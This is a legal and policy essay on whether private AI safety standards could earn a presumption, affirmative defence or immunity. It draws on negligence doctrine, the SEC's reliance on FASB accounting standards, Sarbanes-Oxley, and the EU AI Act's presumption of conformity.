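# Whether private AI safety standards can earn a legal presumption or safe harbour

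## What legal weight a private standard can carry

A private standard is a technical or procedural rule written by a non-state body. The state sometimes gives such a rule legal weight. In 1973, for example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced that it would treat the standards of one private accounting board as authoritative. Could a legislature, regulator or court do the same for private AI safety standards, so that a developer that followed one could avoid some penalty or liability?

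Frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models, already publish documents that could serve as standards or as raw material for them. A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a developer's published account of how it tests those models for severe risks and what it does once a model reaches a set level of risk. Evaluation criteria are the tests, measures and pass marks used to judge a model's risk or its safeguards, such as the "High" and "Critical" thresholds for cyber capability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have made safety plans compulsory, but the governor vetoed it. Developers would have had to explain how they would test for and reduce the risk of "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

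Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that five to ten companies build frontier AI systems in the United States. They also describe considerable disagreement over how to measure dangerous properties in a model and which properties should cause concern, so a safety standard for these systems would rest on weaker knowledge than a wiring code does.

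### From evidence to immunity

Suppose an injured person sues a developer, and the developer responds that it complied with a standard. The weakest legal effect compliance can have is to count as relevant evidence. The developer may tell the jury about it, and the jury may give it as much weight as it likes, or none.

A rebuttable presumption is stronger, at least in theory. The court treats the developer as having used reasonable care unless the claimant brings enough evidence to the contrary. The amount of evidence required depends on the kind of presumption.

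An affirmative defence lets the developer win by proving the facts the defence requires, such as that it held a valid certificate, even if the claimant has proved carelessness. Immunity goes further because the claimant has no claim to bring, and a judge may be able to end the case before the developer hands over any documents.

An affirmative defence can come close to immunity in practice. An early version of California's SB 813 made certification by a private body an affirmative defence to claims for personal injury and property damage. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), in *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations*, called the result "near total immunity" because it excluded only intentional misconduct. The committee imagined a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway, where one kills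 a pedestrian. Under that version, the pedestrian's family could recover nothing from the company or the software's developer. The bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption, and the final wording weakened this further by treating certification only as evidence.

People use "safe harbour" for any rule that protects those who meet stated conditions from some liability or penalty. The phrase could describe a presumption, a defence or an immunity, so it is not a separate level on this scale, and it means very little until somebody specifies which one is meant.

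A standard can also hurt a defendant developer that departed from it. The claimant will want to tell the jury about the departure, and negligence law gives departure somewhat more weight than compliance.

### What courts do when no statute intervenes

To win a negligence case, a claimant must show that the defendant fell below the standard of care and that this caused the harm. The standard of care is the level of caution a court expects of a reasonable person or company in the defendant's position. Courts mostly treat private standards as evidence of industry custom, meaning what people in the trade normally do.

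American courts have not always agreed on how to treat custom in negligence cases. Kritchevsky recounts in *What Does Law Have to Do With It?* (2018) that some older courts called it the "unbending test" of negligence, so a business that did what its competitors did was safe from liability. Others refused to hear evidence of custom at all. Courts no longer follow either view. The case lawyers cite for the modern rule concerns two tugboats.

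In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater around midnight in fair weather, then met a gale off New Jersey and lost a barge each. The weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of rising wind that evening, but neither master heard it because their personal radios did not work. Only one towing company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner could fairly say that it had followed the usual practice.

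In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable even though they had followed common practice in their trade. He reasoned that common practice is usually prudent, but that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

Hand arguably went further than he needed to. He acknowledged that there was no custom about radios, since some tugs carried them and some did not, and in that situation he was content to conclude that the careful owners were right and the rest "too slack". This narrower reasoning may matter more for frontier AI than the famous passage does, because an industry of five to ten firms hardly has customs in the ordinary sense. If one developer runs a test that the others skip, a claimant can argue that the test was available to all of them, much as Hand observed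 that a decent radio cost little and worked reliably.

Hand's rule is now generally accepted. The American Law Institute, a private body whose text binds nobody until a court adopts it, included the rule in its summary of American injury law, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010). Under section 13, compliance with custom is evidence that the defendant was not negligent, but a jury can still find negligence. The *Restatement* reported that no American jurisdiction took a different view. Its commentary applies the rule to private standards that amount to a custom.

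Section 16 applies the same rule to statutes and regulations, so even obeying the law is only evidence of care. A motorist who keeps to the speed limit in terrible weather may still be negligent, because the limit is a minimum set for ordinary conditions. Kritchevsky traces both sections to a similar worry that companies left to themselves may take too few precautions and that lawmakers may pay too little attention to potential victims. If a defendant complied with a statute, a judge can sometimes rule in their favor without sending the question to a jury, but only where nothing about the circumstances was unusual. A developer seems unlikely to succeed with that argument after a novel AI-assisted attack.

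The one exception in the commentary to section 16 is that a legislature may make compliance a defence by statute. Without such a statute, a private AI standard would normally carry the least legal weight. Jury instructions show how little that guarantees. Under New Mexico's instruction, as published by NMOneSource, compliance with industry standards is evidence of ordinary care but "not conclusive". In *Doe v. USA Swimming* (2022), a California Court of Appeal case, the trial judge had told jurors only that they could consider customs or practices in the community.

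One of the main disagreements about AI certification is whether it is enough that a company can argue that complying with a private standard satisfied its duty of care. The Consumer Attorneys of California, a group that opposed SB 813, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that it is. The group said companies can already make this argument when the standard is good, and that injured people should not lose their claims because of a poor one. I think the developers' best reply is about predictability.

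A jury that decides how much weight to give compliance may give it none, and two juries may treat identical conduct differently. The Restatement makes a similar point elsewhere, justifying binding rules partly by the unequal results and high costs of leaving recurring questions to juries.

Some fields treat custom differently. For doctors, professional custom sets the standard of care, as the open casebook H2O's *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence* explains. In design-defect claims, a manufacturer generally cannot use industry custom to show that its choice of design was reasonable, though custom may bear on the comparison of the design's risks and benefits, according to the law firm Severson's summary of a 2018 California Supreme Court decision. Wittlin's *Evidence of Compliance* reports that Pennsylvania's Supreme Court broadly excluded evidence of compliance from product cases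 in late 2023, which is a minority position.

Until the 1960s, courts often kept private safety codes from juries. In 1934 a federal appeals court excluded an electrical safety code because it only recorded its compilers' opinions in "a controversial and developing science". Five years later Alabama's Supreme Court admitted the same code in a case about a roofer who died after touching electric wires. Alabama's view eventually prevailed, but an opponent of AI evaluation criteria could still raise the federal court's objection.

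### When departing from a standard counts against the defendant

Under section 13, departing from custom in a way that increases risk is evidence of negligence, though again not conclusive. The legal scholar Clarence Morris explained in the 1940s that this evidence tends to persuade because a departure suggests that a safer method existed, that others could afford it, and that the defendant either failed to learn of it or chose not to use it. Evidence of compliance, by contrast, leaves open whether the whole trade was careless. A defendant who departed from custom can still answer that the custom was foolish or that the defendant dealt with the risk in another way.

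A safety framework is usually one company's own rulebook, not an industry custom. The Restatement is wary of letting claimants use a company's safety manual against it, since the company may have promised more than reasonable care requires. It treats such evidence as more relevant where the claimant relied on the company's rules in choosing to do business with it, and otherwise leaves admissibility to the circumstances of each case. A developer that expects its framework to be used against it in court has a reason to promise less.

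Breaking a safety statute is much worse for a defendant than breaking a private standard. Under section 14 of the *Restatement (3d) on Torts*, someone who violates a statute is negligent without further argument (negligence per se) if the statute is meant to prevent that type of accident and to protect people like the victim. Section 15 allows a few excuses, such as a reasonable attempt to comply. Private standards do not normally trigger the rule, but Kritchevsky notes that courts have applied it to private standards that a legislature had ratified. Developers who want a statute to name their preferred standard should therefore check whether the statute would make it compulsory, since a developer that stays out of a voluntary scheme breaks no law.

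Kritchevsky finds it hard to justify treating statutes and private standards differently on grounds of expertise, because the private body often knows more than the legislature. She argues that the difference makes sense only if it rests on the legislature's decision to change injury law. She would prefer courts to treat breaches of statute as mere evidence too. On either view, an AI standard does not bind a jury just because experts wrote it.

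### Two kinds of presumption

A party to a lawsuit can carry two burdens. The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find in that party's favour on some fact. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the jury, and the party that carries it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

Some presumptions shift only the burden of producing evidence. This is the default in federal civil cases under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Idaho has a similar but more detailed rule. Under it, if the opposing party brings no adequate evidence, the court deems the presumed fact proved. Evidence is adequate if reasonable minds could conclude from it that the fact does not exist. Under California Evidence Code section 604, once such evidence comes in, the jury decides the question "without regard to the presumption".

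Other presumptions also shift the burden of persuasion, so the opposing party must prove that the presumed fact is false rather than merely raise doubt about it. North Dakota Courts describe their state's general rule this way and acknowledge that it gives presumptions a stronger effect than the federal rule does.

California uses both kinds of presumption and sorts them by purpose. Under section 603 of the California Evidence Code (2009 edition), a presumption is the weaker kind if its only purpose is to make the particular lawsuit easier to decide. Under section 605, it is the stronger kind if it serves some wider policy, such as the stability of property titles, and section 606 then places the burden of proof on the opposing party. A presumption that rewarded AI certification would presumably exist to encourage certification, which looks like a wider policy. But a legislature can choose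 its own wording, and the presumption in the April 2025 amendments to SB 813 reads more like the weaker kind, because it gave way to "admissible evidence the court finds is contrary to the presumption".

Even in federal court, state law governs the effect of a presumption when it supplies the rule for the claim or defence, as it does in an ordinary negligence suit (Federal Rule of Evidence 302).

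### The hospital lawsuit

In a hypothetical case, a private body certifies that a developer's model meets its standard for resisting misuse in cyberattacks. An attacker uses the model to shut down a hospital, which loses $40 million and sues the developer for negligence. If we assume that the developer owed the hospital a duty of care and that the model's help caused the loss (a real developer would dispute both), the only question left is whether the developer was careful enough. The evidence on that question is evenly balanced after the jury has heard all of it, including the certificate wherever it counts as evidence.

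The table gives the winner, and adds a variant in which the hospital's evidence is slightly the stronger.

| Effect of the certificate | Evidence evenly balanced | Hospital slightly ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant evidence | Developer | Hospital |
| Presumption that disappears | Developer | Hospital |
| Presumption that shifts the burden of persuasion | Developer | Hospital |
| Affirmative defence | Developer | Developer |
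| Immunity | Developer | Developer |

The developer wins every tie, and in the first three rows this does not depend on the certificate's legal status. *Burdens, Presumptions, and Inferences under the California Evidence Code* (Micheli, 2024) explains that a party must prove each fact essential to its own claim or defence. Negligence is essential to the hospital's claim, so the hospital loses if there is a tie on negligence. The certificate may have helped to produce the tie by persuading some jurors, but any relevant evidence can do that.

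The weaker presumption disappears once the hospital brings adequate evidence of carelessness. The stronger one requires the hospital to prove that the developer did not take reasonable care, which it already had to prove in a negligence case. A presumption of reasonable care therefore adds little in such a case unless the legislature also requires unusually strong proof to rebut it. It might still help the developer slightly, for instance in settlement talks.

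An affirmative defence changes the result when the evidence of negligence favours the hospital. If the developer proves that its certificate was valid at the relevant time, it wins despite its carelessness. The developer bears the burden of proof on that point, so if the evidence of validity is evenly balanced, the defence fails and the case is again decided on negligence. With immunity, the case may never reach a jury, and the hospital bears the $40 million loss however careless the developer was.

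Suppose the developer had departed from the standard. A court that treated the departure as ordinary evidence could find for the hospital in an otherwise evenly balanced case. If a statute made the standard compulsory and the rule of negligence per se applied, the court would find the developer careless without weighing the departure against other evidence, unless the developer had a valid excuse.

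A few states instead presume negligence from a breach of statute, and there the two kinds of presumption can lead to different outcomes. Suppose the evidence is evenly balanced even after the jury has considered the breach. If the presumption disappears once the developer brings contrary evidence, the hospital still has the burden of persuasion and loses. If the presumption shifts that burden, the developer has to prove that it was careful, which balanced evidence doesn't do, so it owes $40 million.

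### Presumptions that bind a regulator and presumptions that bind a court

Apart from what the developer owes the hospital, a state regulator might want to fine the developer for breaking an AI safety statute. A regulator-facing presumption would require officials to start by assuming that a developer which met the private standard also met the statute. The SEC's 1973 policy concerned its own treatment of company accounts, and the European Union's presumption of conformity concerns whether a product meets EU legislation. Neither establishes that a company took reasonable care towards the person suing it.

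Protection from a regulator is separate from protection in a lawsuit, though people often confuse them, perhaps because the word "presumption" is used for both. Suppose a regulator treats a developer's certificate as a strong presumption of compliance and drops a fine. If a hospital then sues, the developer can argue that it complied with the statute, but under section 16 of the Restatement the jury can treat that compliance only as evidence, the weakest form of legal weight. Likewise, even full immunity from the hospital's claim would not stop a fine unless the legislature had also limited the regulator's powers.

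Legislatures can make a presumption that applies before a regulator carry over to lawsuits. Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, identifies three doctrines that govern how regulation affects injury claims: negligence per se, the defence of regulatory compliance, and pre-emption, by which federal law displaces claims under state law. He reports that a substantial body of scholarship considers all three muddled, which he attributes to a mistaken focus on each statute's purpose. If a legislature creates a presumption for its regulator but does not mention lawsuits, judges have to use those doctrines to decide how the presumption affects them.

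## The accounting rule of 1938 and 1973

The SEC's policy on company accounts creates a presumption that applies before a regulator, and some of the 2026 proposals would put an AI standards body under the SEC too. Companies that sell shares to the American public must file financial statements with the SEC. Investors can compare those statements only if companies measure profit in roughly the same way, so someone has to choose the methods.

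Congress gave that power to the federal government in the Securities Act of 1933 and transferred it to the SEC when it created the agency a year later. The SEC has mostly left the choice to accountants, through two short policy statements issued in 1938 and 1973.

### The 1938 release

In its first years the SEC settled accounting disputes one company at a time. Some companies used a doubtful method and explained it in a footnote, and nobody was sure how far a footnote could excuse bad figures. The commissioners disagreed about whether to write a uniform system of accounts or let practice develop among accountants. The chief accountant, Carman Blough, argued that the agency lacked the time and resources to write standards, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Substantial Authoritative Support*.

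The Commission was still divided in April 1938, and it got around the problem by issuing Accounting Series Release No. 4. From then on, the SEC would ask whether a company's accounting method had "substantial authoritative support", a phrase it did not define. If a method lacked such support and the matter was material (important enough to affect an investor's decision), the SEC would presume that the accounts were misleading or inaccurate, whatever the footnotes disclosed. Large (1979), in *SEC Accounting Series Release No. 150*, quotes this central passage.

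If a method had support but the SEC disagreed with it, the company could keep its figures and explain the point in a footnote, unless the SEC had already published a position on it. An opinion published by the chief accountant counted as such a position. The SEC could therefore settle any accounting question by publishing an answer, and until it did, accountants had a good deal of freedom.

### The 1973 release

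By 1973 the accounting profession had tried two standard-setting bodies and found both inadequate. The Committee on Accounting Procedure issued 51 bulletins between 1939 and 1959. The Accounting Principles Board, which replaced it, issued 31 opinions, but its members were unpaid part-timers and it had no research staff of its own. The profession then set up the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), with seven full-time salaried members who had to give up their other business ties.

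In Accounting Series Release No. 150, *Statement of Policy on the Establishment and Improvement of Accounting Principles* (1973), the SEC announced that it would treat FASB's standards as having substantial authoritative support and practices contrary to them as having none. It gave the older bodies' pronouncements the same status until FASB replaced them.

For example, in 1974 FASB required companies to charge research and development costs against profit in the year they incurred them. Suppose a drug company spread those costs over ten years instead, and said so in a footnote. Before the FASB standard, the company could have kept its figures if it found enough authorities that supported its method. Afterwards, the SEC would have presumed that the accounts were misleading despite the footnote, because the method contradicted the standard.

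A company that followed FASB's standards avoided the presumption that its accounts were misleading, but the SEC did not presume them to be accurate. The SEC also kept the right to accept or require another method if unusual circumstances would make the FASB method misleading.

The SEC (1977) later told a court that FASB's lawyers had proposed a formal rule under which FASB's standards would count as having substantial authoritative support until the SEC provided otherwise. Large thought that such a rule would merely have stated the obvious. The lawyers' draft did not mention contrary practices, and the SEC added that these would be considered to lack such support. That addition probably gave the standards most of their force, because a company could no longer look for support elsewhere to justify departing from them.

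### Why the SEC used a private body

In 1973 the commissioners gave the accounting profession's expertise, energy and resources as their reasons. They were also impressed that the private sector was willing to pay for the new board, FASB. By 1976 it had a staff of about 81, none of them on the government payroll.

The year before, the Wheat study group, appointed by leaders of the accounting profession, had made a fuller argument against moving the work into government. The Financial Accounting Foundation and FASB's *Statement of Position* (1976) repeats it. The group feared that a public agency would give way more easily to interest groups, and thought agencies already involved in accounting had often been inflexible. It doubted that leading accountants would keep giving their time to a government project, and expected many of them to become mere advocates for their clients. It also foresaw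 one set of rules for SEC-regulated companies and another for everybody else.

This advice was hardly neutral because, as Large points out, the people who appointed the group were anxious to avoid government rule-making. But the private board did let the public take part in setting standards. Before issuing a standard, FASB sent a discussion memorandum to about 25,000 people, held public hearings, published a draft, took comments on it and deliberated again. The SEC (1976) described this procedure to the court.

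The profession had also begun to enforce the standards on itself. In early 1973 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the professional body that had designated FASB, adopted Rule 203 of its ethics code. The rule required members to follow the designated board's standards or show why a departure was necessary, and the institute could suspend or expel a member who broke it. Congress had considered a corps of federal auditors in 1933 but chose to rely on certificates from these independent accountants instead. When the SEC recognised the standards' status in December 1973, the accountants who checked company accounts had already agreed to respect it.

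### How the SEC kept the last word

In 1962 Congress gave companies a tax credit for buying equipment. A company that earned a $70,000 credit on a machine with a ten-year life could add the whole sum to that year's profit or spread it over the machine's life at $7,000 a year. The Accounting Principles Board chose the second method that December. Four of the board members from the eight largest accounting firms dissented, and three said their firms would not follow the opinion, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards*. Industry and government complained that companies would have less reason to invest if they could not report the full benefit at once.

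The SEC refused to back the board. In January 1963 it announced that it would also accept a compromise that put 48% of the credit ($33,600 in this example) into profit immediately and spread the rest. Regulated industries could take the full amount at once if their own regulators authorised or required it. Barr (1963), the SEC's chief accountant, attributed the decision to the "substantial diversity of opinion". The board gave way in March 1964 and accepted immediate recognition, over what the SEC Historical Society calls a stinging dissent by Leonard Spacek, of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Zeff (2007), in *SEC preempts the Accounting Principles Board in 1965*, describes another defeat for the board soon afterwards, over deferred taxes on instalment sales.

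After recognizing FASB in 1973, the SEC could still overrule its standards, as it did on oil and gas accounting. Suppose an oil company drills ten wells at $5 million each and finds oil in two. Under the "successful efforts" method, it charges the $40 million cost of the dry wells against profit at once and spreads only the remaining $10 million over later production. Under the "full cost" method, it spreads all $50 million. In December 1977 FASB required successful efforts. Many smaller exploration companies used full cost and objected that the change would hurt their reported profits and their ability to raise money. In August 1978 the SEC said it would accept either method while it developed its own, based on the value of oil and gas reserves, an effort it later abandoned. FASB suspended its requirement in early 1979.

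In both disputes the SEC loosened the private board's standard after companies complained, leaving them more choice than the board had wanted to allow. An override can therefore weaken a standard as well as protect against a lax one. AI developers would have the same reason to lobby the supervisor of an AI standards body.

### Arthur Andersen's challenge

In June 1976 Arthur Andersen, then one of the eight largest accounting firms, petitioned the SEC to revoke the 1973 release, and six weeks later it sued. The firm's *Request for Action by Commission With Respect to Certain Rules and Pronouncements* (1976) argued that the SEC had turned about 700 pages of private pronouncements into binding rules. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and invite comments, which the SEC had not done. The SEC had also adopted standards that FASB had not yet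 issued. FASB had issued one standard when the release came out and twelve by the time of the petition.

Arthur Andersen accepted that FASB's standards might serve as "a type of 'safe harbor'" for companies that followed them. The firm objected to the other half of the policy, the SEC's presumption that contrary practices were misleading. It called this the most sweeping accounting rule the SEC had ever issued. In court, it also argued that the SEC had unconstitutionally handed lawmaking power to a private group.

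The SEC replied that the release was only a general statement of policy, a category exempt from the comment procedure. It said the release announced a rebuttable presumption for staff to use when reviewing filings and created no legal duty. If the SEC took a company to court, it would have to prove under some other provision, without relying on the release, that the accounts were materially misleading. Nor could it seek an injunction or bar an accountant from practice for breaching the release alone. The SEC argued that if the release bound nobody, it could not have delegated any power to FASB. Andersen had conceded in its brief that companies sometimes departed from FASB's standards without objection from the agency, and that the policy did not bind courts.

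Large was unconvinced. He relied on a 1942 Supreme Court decision that judged an agency's order by its effect rather than its label, and he found the wording of the 1973 release close to a command. He thought the SEC wanted compliance and called the release a policy only to avoid the public procedure. He also noted that in 1972 the SEC had amended its accounting regulation to incorporate all its accounting releases, which weakens the claim that this one was not a rule. The SEC seems to have been right about what it would have to prove in court, but Large probably better described how the release felt to a company that needed to sell shares and could not risk a dispute with the agency.

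The judge refused a temporary order in August 1976 and a preliminary injunction that September, describing the release in an oral opinion as a method the SEC would use to evaluate accounting principles. In March 1978 he dismissed the case for lack of standing because Andersen had not shown that the release had caused it economic harm. He also disapproved of the firm suing before the SEC had finished considering its petition. The SEC won without a full ruling on whether the release was lawful.

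The SEC had also won by arguing that the release did very little. An agency that adopted a private AI standard only as policy could try the same defence, but it would then struggle to argue that the standard bound developers.

The SEC has since moved half of the policy into a formal regulation. Under *Form, order, and terminology*, a section of its accounting regulation, the SEC presumes that accounts that do not follow generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP) are misleading or inaccurate, whatever the footnotes disclose, unless it has provided otherwise. FASB's standards form the basis of GAAP. The section contains no presumption that accounts that follow GAAP are accurate.

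### Fraud and tax

A company or auditor that satisfied the SEC's staff could still lose in court. In *United States v. Simon* (1969), a federal appeals court upheld the fraud convictions of two partners and a senior associate at a large accounting firm. Their client, Continental Vending, had lent about $3.5 million to an affiliate, which had lent money on to Continental's president, who could not repay it. The accounts did not reveal that the money had gone to him, or that the collateral was mostly Continental's own securities.

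Eight expert witnesses testified that accounting principles did not require the auditors to disclose more. The defendants wanted the trial judge to tell jurors that compliance with those principles was a complete defence. He told them instead to ask whether the accounts as a whole fairly presented the company's position. The appeals court approved this instruction and held that compliance with professional standards might be very persuasive evidence of good faith but was not conclusive. Judge Henry Friendly reasoned that accounting principles guide an accountant in the usual case, where there is no reason to suspect that the managers are dishonest.

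Negligence law treats industry custom in much the same way, though here the defendants faced prison. The decision predated FASB, but the SEC did not think its 1973 policy had changed the rule. In 1977 it cited *Simon* for the view that companies could not use even generally accepted principles if the result would be deceptive. Its chief accountant had already concluded from court cases that following those principles gave no "complete absolution" from civil or criminal liability.

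In *Thor Power Tool Co. v. Commissioner* (1979), a toolmaker tried to extend the presumption to tax law. Thor had decided that it held more spare parts than it could sell, so it wrote the excess down to scrap value, which reduced its taxable income. It kept offering the parts at their original prices. The write-down conformed to generally accepted accounting principles, and Thor argued that this made it presumptively valid for tax, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument.

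The Court's main reason was that the two systems have different purposes. Financial accounts protect investors and creditors from being misled, so accountants prefer to understate profit when in doubt. The tax authority must protect public revenue and has no reason to share that preference. The Court also observed that managers can often choose among several treatments of the same facts under accounting principles. If that choice decided the tax bill, a company could to some extent set its own tax.

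The Court's point about choice applies to AI too. If a standard lets developers choose among several tests for the same danger, a presumption in favour of compliance would partly favour whichever test the developer liked best.

The half of the policy that counted against contrary practice might have had a wider effect. Large expected that if investors sued an accountant under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against securities fraud, over accounts that departed from FASB's standards, a court would give the departure considerable weight in deciding whether the accounts were misleading. He doubted that it would be decisive. The investors would still have to prove a guilty state of mind, because the Supreme Court had held in 1976 that negligence was not enough. But lower courts were accepting recklessness, and Large worried that an accountant who had consciously chosen the wrong principle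 might be found reckless. He concluded that if the SEC had meant to create a safe harbour for accountants, it had failed.

### What changed after Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after using separate entities to keep large liabilities off its balance sheet. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed too. Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which expressly authorized the SEC's reliance on a private standard setter.

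Section 108 allows the SEC to recognise a private body's accounting principles as "generally accepted". To qualify, the body must have trustees who serve the public interest, most of whom have not been associated with a public accounting firm in the previous two years. It must also have procedures for dealing promptly with new accounting problems by majority vote, keep its standards current, and consider whether international convergence would help investors. The SEC must also find that the body can improve financial reporting and protect investors.

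FASB had depended heavily on voluntary contributions, and in 1976 it warned that much of this support might disappear if the SEC withdrew its recognition. Section 109 of the Act replaced voluntary contributions with a compulsory annual fee on public companies, in proportion to their market value. A company that dislikes a standard can no longer stop paying, although the SEC now reviews FASB's budget every year.

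The SEC (2003) then found that FASB and its parent foundation met the criteria. It told companies that they were "required to continue to comply" with FASB's standards unless it directed otherwise, but stated a few pages later that this was not a rule requiring public comment. By then Congress had expressly authorised the recognition, so Andersen's old objection was much weaker.

The same statement describes a closer relationship between the SEC and FASB than the one of 1973. The foundation makes the final decision on FASB's members, but the SEC expects advance notice and a chance to give its views. SEC staff can refer urgent problems to FASB and expect a timely answer. But the SEC promised not to dictate the outcome of FASB's projects so long as the conclusions served investors. It said it had rarely refused to accept a FASB standard, partly because it respected the board's independence.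 The Act lets the SEC recognise more than one private body or write accounting standards itself.

Sarbanes-Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to register, inspect and discipline the firms that audit public companies. Until then the profession had largely policed its own audits. The PCAOB writes auditing standards, which govern how auditors check a company's accounts, while FASB writes the accounting standards the company has to meet. Unlike FASB's standards, the PCAOB's need SEC approval before they take effect.

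### The argument in 2026

Current academic criticism centres on that difference. Steven Schwarcz, a law professor at Duke, argues in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Private Ordering* (2026) that the SEC has given FASB "full delegation". FASB both writes the standards and puts them into effect, and the SEC seldom uses its veto. He would prefer a limited delegation, in which FASB proposed standards and the SEC had to endorse them. He says accounting standards in the United Kingdom already work this way.

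Schwarcz's main examples are Enron and the investment bank Lehman Brothers. Under the accounting rules of the time, Enron could leave an entity's debts off its balance sheet if outsiders supplied at least 3% of the entity's equity. Schwarcz says Enron complied with that rule in all but one instance. Lehman used another FASB standard to remove liabilities from its balance sheet temporarily. In both cases, accounts that followed the rules hid the danger from investors. Lehman failed in 2008, six years after Sarbanes-Oxley, which reformed auditing but changed much less about how FASB writes standards.

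Schwarcz blames conflicts of interest. Duke Law School's *Private ordering* (2026), a summary of his research, reports that auditors and preparers of company accounts make up most of FASB's seven-member board. Investors have asked for decades for better reporting of intangible assets and cash flows, while the board has spent its time on simplifications that help preparers. The criteria in section 108 limit the accounting firms' influence over the trustees but reserve no board seats for investors. Schwarcz would replace at least one member of the current majority. His complaint that members are subject to their own rules seems weaker, since they serve full time and have given up their outside positions, though they may still sympathise with their former profession.

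Schwarcz accepts part of the case for delegation. He thinks private ordering, his term for handing regulatory work to private bodies, usually succeeds because private experts often know more than officials and should in principle feel less political pressure. FASB argued against something close to his remedy in 1976, when the alternative was for the SEC to adopt each standard as a formal rule. The Financial Accounting Foundation and FASB predicted that nobody would give a new standard full weight while the SEC considered it, and that good people would not work for a board that only gave advice. FASB was defending its own authority, but such a delay would be a serious problem in a field that changes as quickly as AI.

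The SEC's past overrides also make endorsement look less promising than Schwarcz suggests. When the agency intervened over the investment credit and oil and gas, companies got more freedom and investors got accounts that were harder to compare. An official reviewer might have noticed that a 3% threshold was easy to manipulate, or might have approved it. Schwarcz's proposal to put more investors on the board seems more likely to help, because it would change the board's priorities before it starts writing a standard.

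### What the presumption rested on

The accounting presumption depended on the following features. Most were in place by 1973, and Congress added others after Enron.

- The SEC had statutory power to write the standards itself, so companies could not escape regulation by letting the private board fail.
- The SEC named one board, which inherited more than thirty years of written standards and working practice.
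- Board members worked full time and gave up outside business ties. They published drafts and held hearings before they decided.
- Since Sarbanes-Oxley, a compulsory fee has paid for the board. Before that, it relied on support that the industry could withdraw.
- Outside auditors checked each company's accounts against the standards, and their professional body could expel members who ignored them. The companies paid these auditors, and no public body inspected their work until the PCAOB.
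- Departure had a price. A company that used a contrary method faced a presumption that its accounts were misleading, and it could not cure this with a footnote.
- Companies had to file their accounts with the SEC, whose staff could question them. The agency could also reject a standard, or require another method where the usual one would mislead.
- The presumption governed the SEC's own review of accounts. It did not bind a jury in a fraud case or the tax authority.

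## The European Union's presumption of conformity for AI

The SEC's presumption worked only against companies that departed from a private standard, whereas the presumption in European product law favours companies that follow one. A regulator must presume that a product meeting an officially recognised private standard also meets the law. A company that ignores the standard loses this advantage but may prove its compliance another way.

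Since 1985, EU legislation has set broad "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to private standards bodies. A law might require lifts to stop safely, for example, and a standard would then explain how to test the brakes. The AI Act of 2024 applies this method to "high-risk" AI systems, which are those used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit scoring, policing and emergency services, or built into regulated products such as medical devices. The companies that develop these systems and put them on the market, which the Act calls "providers", must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act does not set a figure for accuracy or a test for bias, so what these requirements mean in practice depends heavily on the standards.

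### From the Commission's request to the presumption

The European Commission, the EU's executive, starts the process by sending a request to a recognised standards body. In 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write standards for AI, and it amended the request in 2025 after the AI Act had passed. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten subjects for the standards, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and quality management.

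A joint committee of the two associations, called JTC 21, writes the drafts. National standards bodies appoint its experts. Commission officials attend as observers, explain the Act and warn of problems, but they do not draft or vote. Each draft then goes through an "enquiry", in which outsiders can comment and national members decide whether they support it. A formal vote normally follows.

The European Commission then decides whether the finished standard is good enough. It described its checklist in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. A standard's wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible and able to show compliance objectively. A year earlier, a dozen officials had tried the checklist on all the AI drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the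 standards fitted together.

The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation, could satisfy the Act's quality management duty. It decided that the standard's concept of risk and overall objective were too different from the Act's. Frontier developers who hope a regulator will adopt their existing safety frameworks may run into the same difficulty.

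If the Commission approves a standard, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The presumption arises only after publication and applies "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations" (*Article 40*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). Public authorities then have the burden of disproving conformity.

Suppose a company sells software that private ambulance firms use to decide which emergency callers get help first. This is a high-risk use, and the company follows a cited standard for quality management. An inspector who doubts the company's internal procedures would have to show that they break the Act. But the presumption does not help the company if the inspector suspects that the software misjudges callers with strong accents, because a quality management standard does not cover accuracy.

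The Commission can refuse to cite a standard but cannot rewrite it. Member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### If the standards bodies do not deliver

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt "common specifications" in place of a missing or inadequate standard. This is a narrower version of the SEC's power to write the rules itself.

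The Commission may adopt common specifications if no standards body accepts its request for a standard, or if the resulting standards are late, do not comply with the request, or do too little to address concerns about fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard cited in the Official Journal, and none expected within a reasonable period. Common specifications create the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. They are somewhat harder to ignore than a standard, because a provider that does not follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. The Commission must repeal them once it cites a standard that covers the same requirements.

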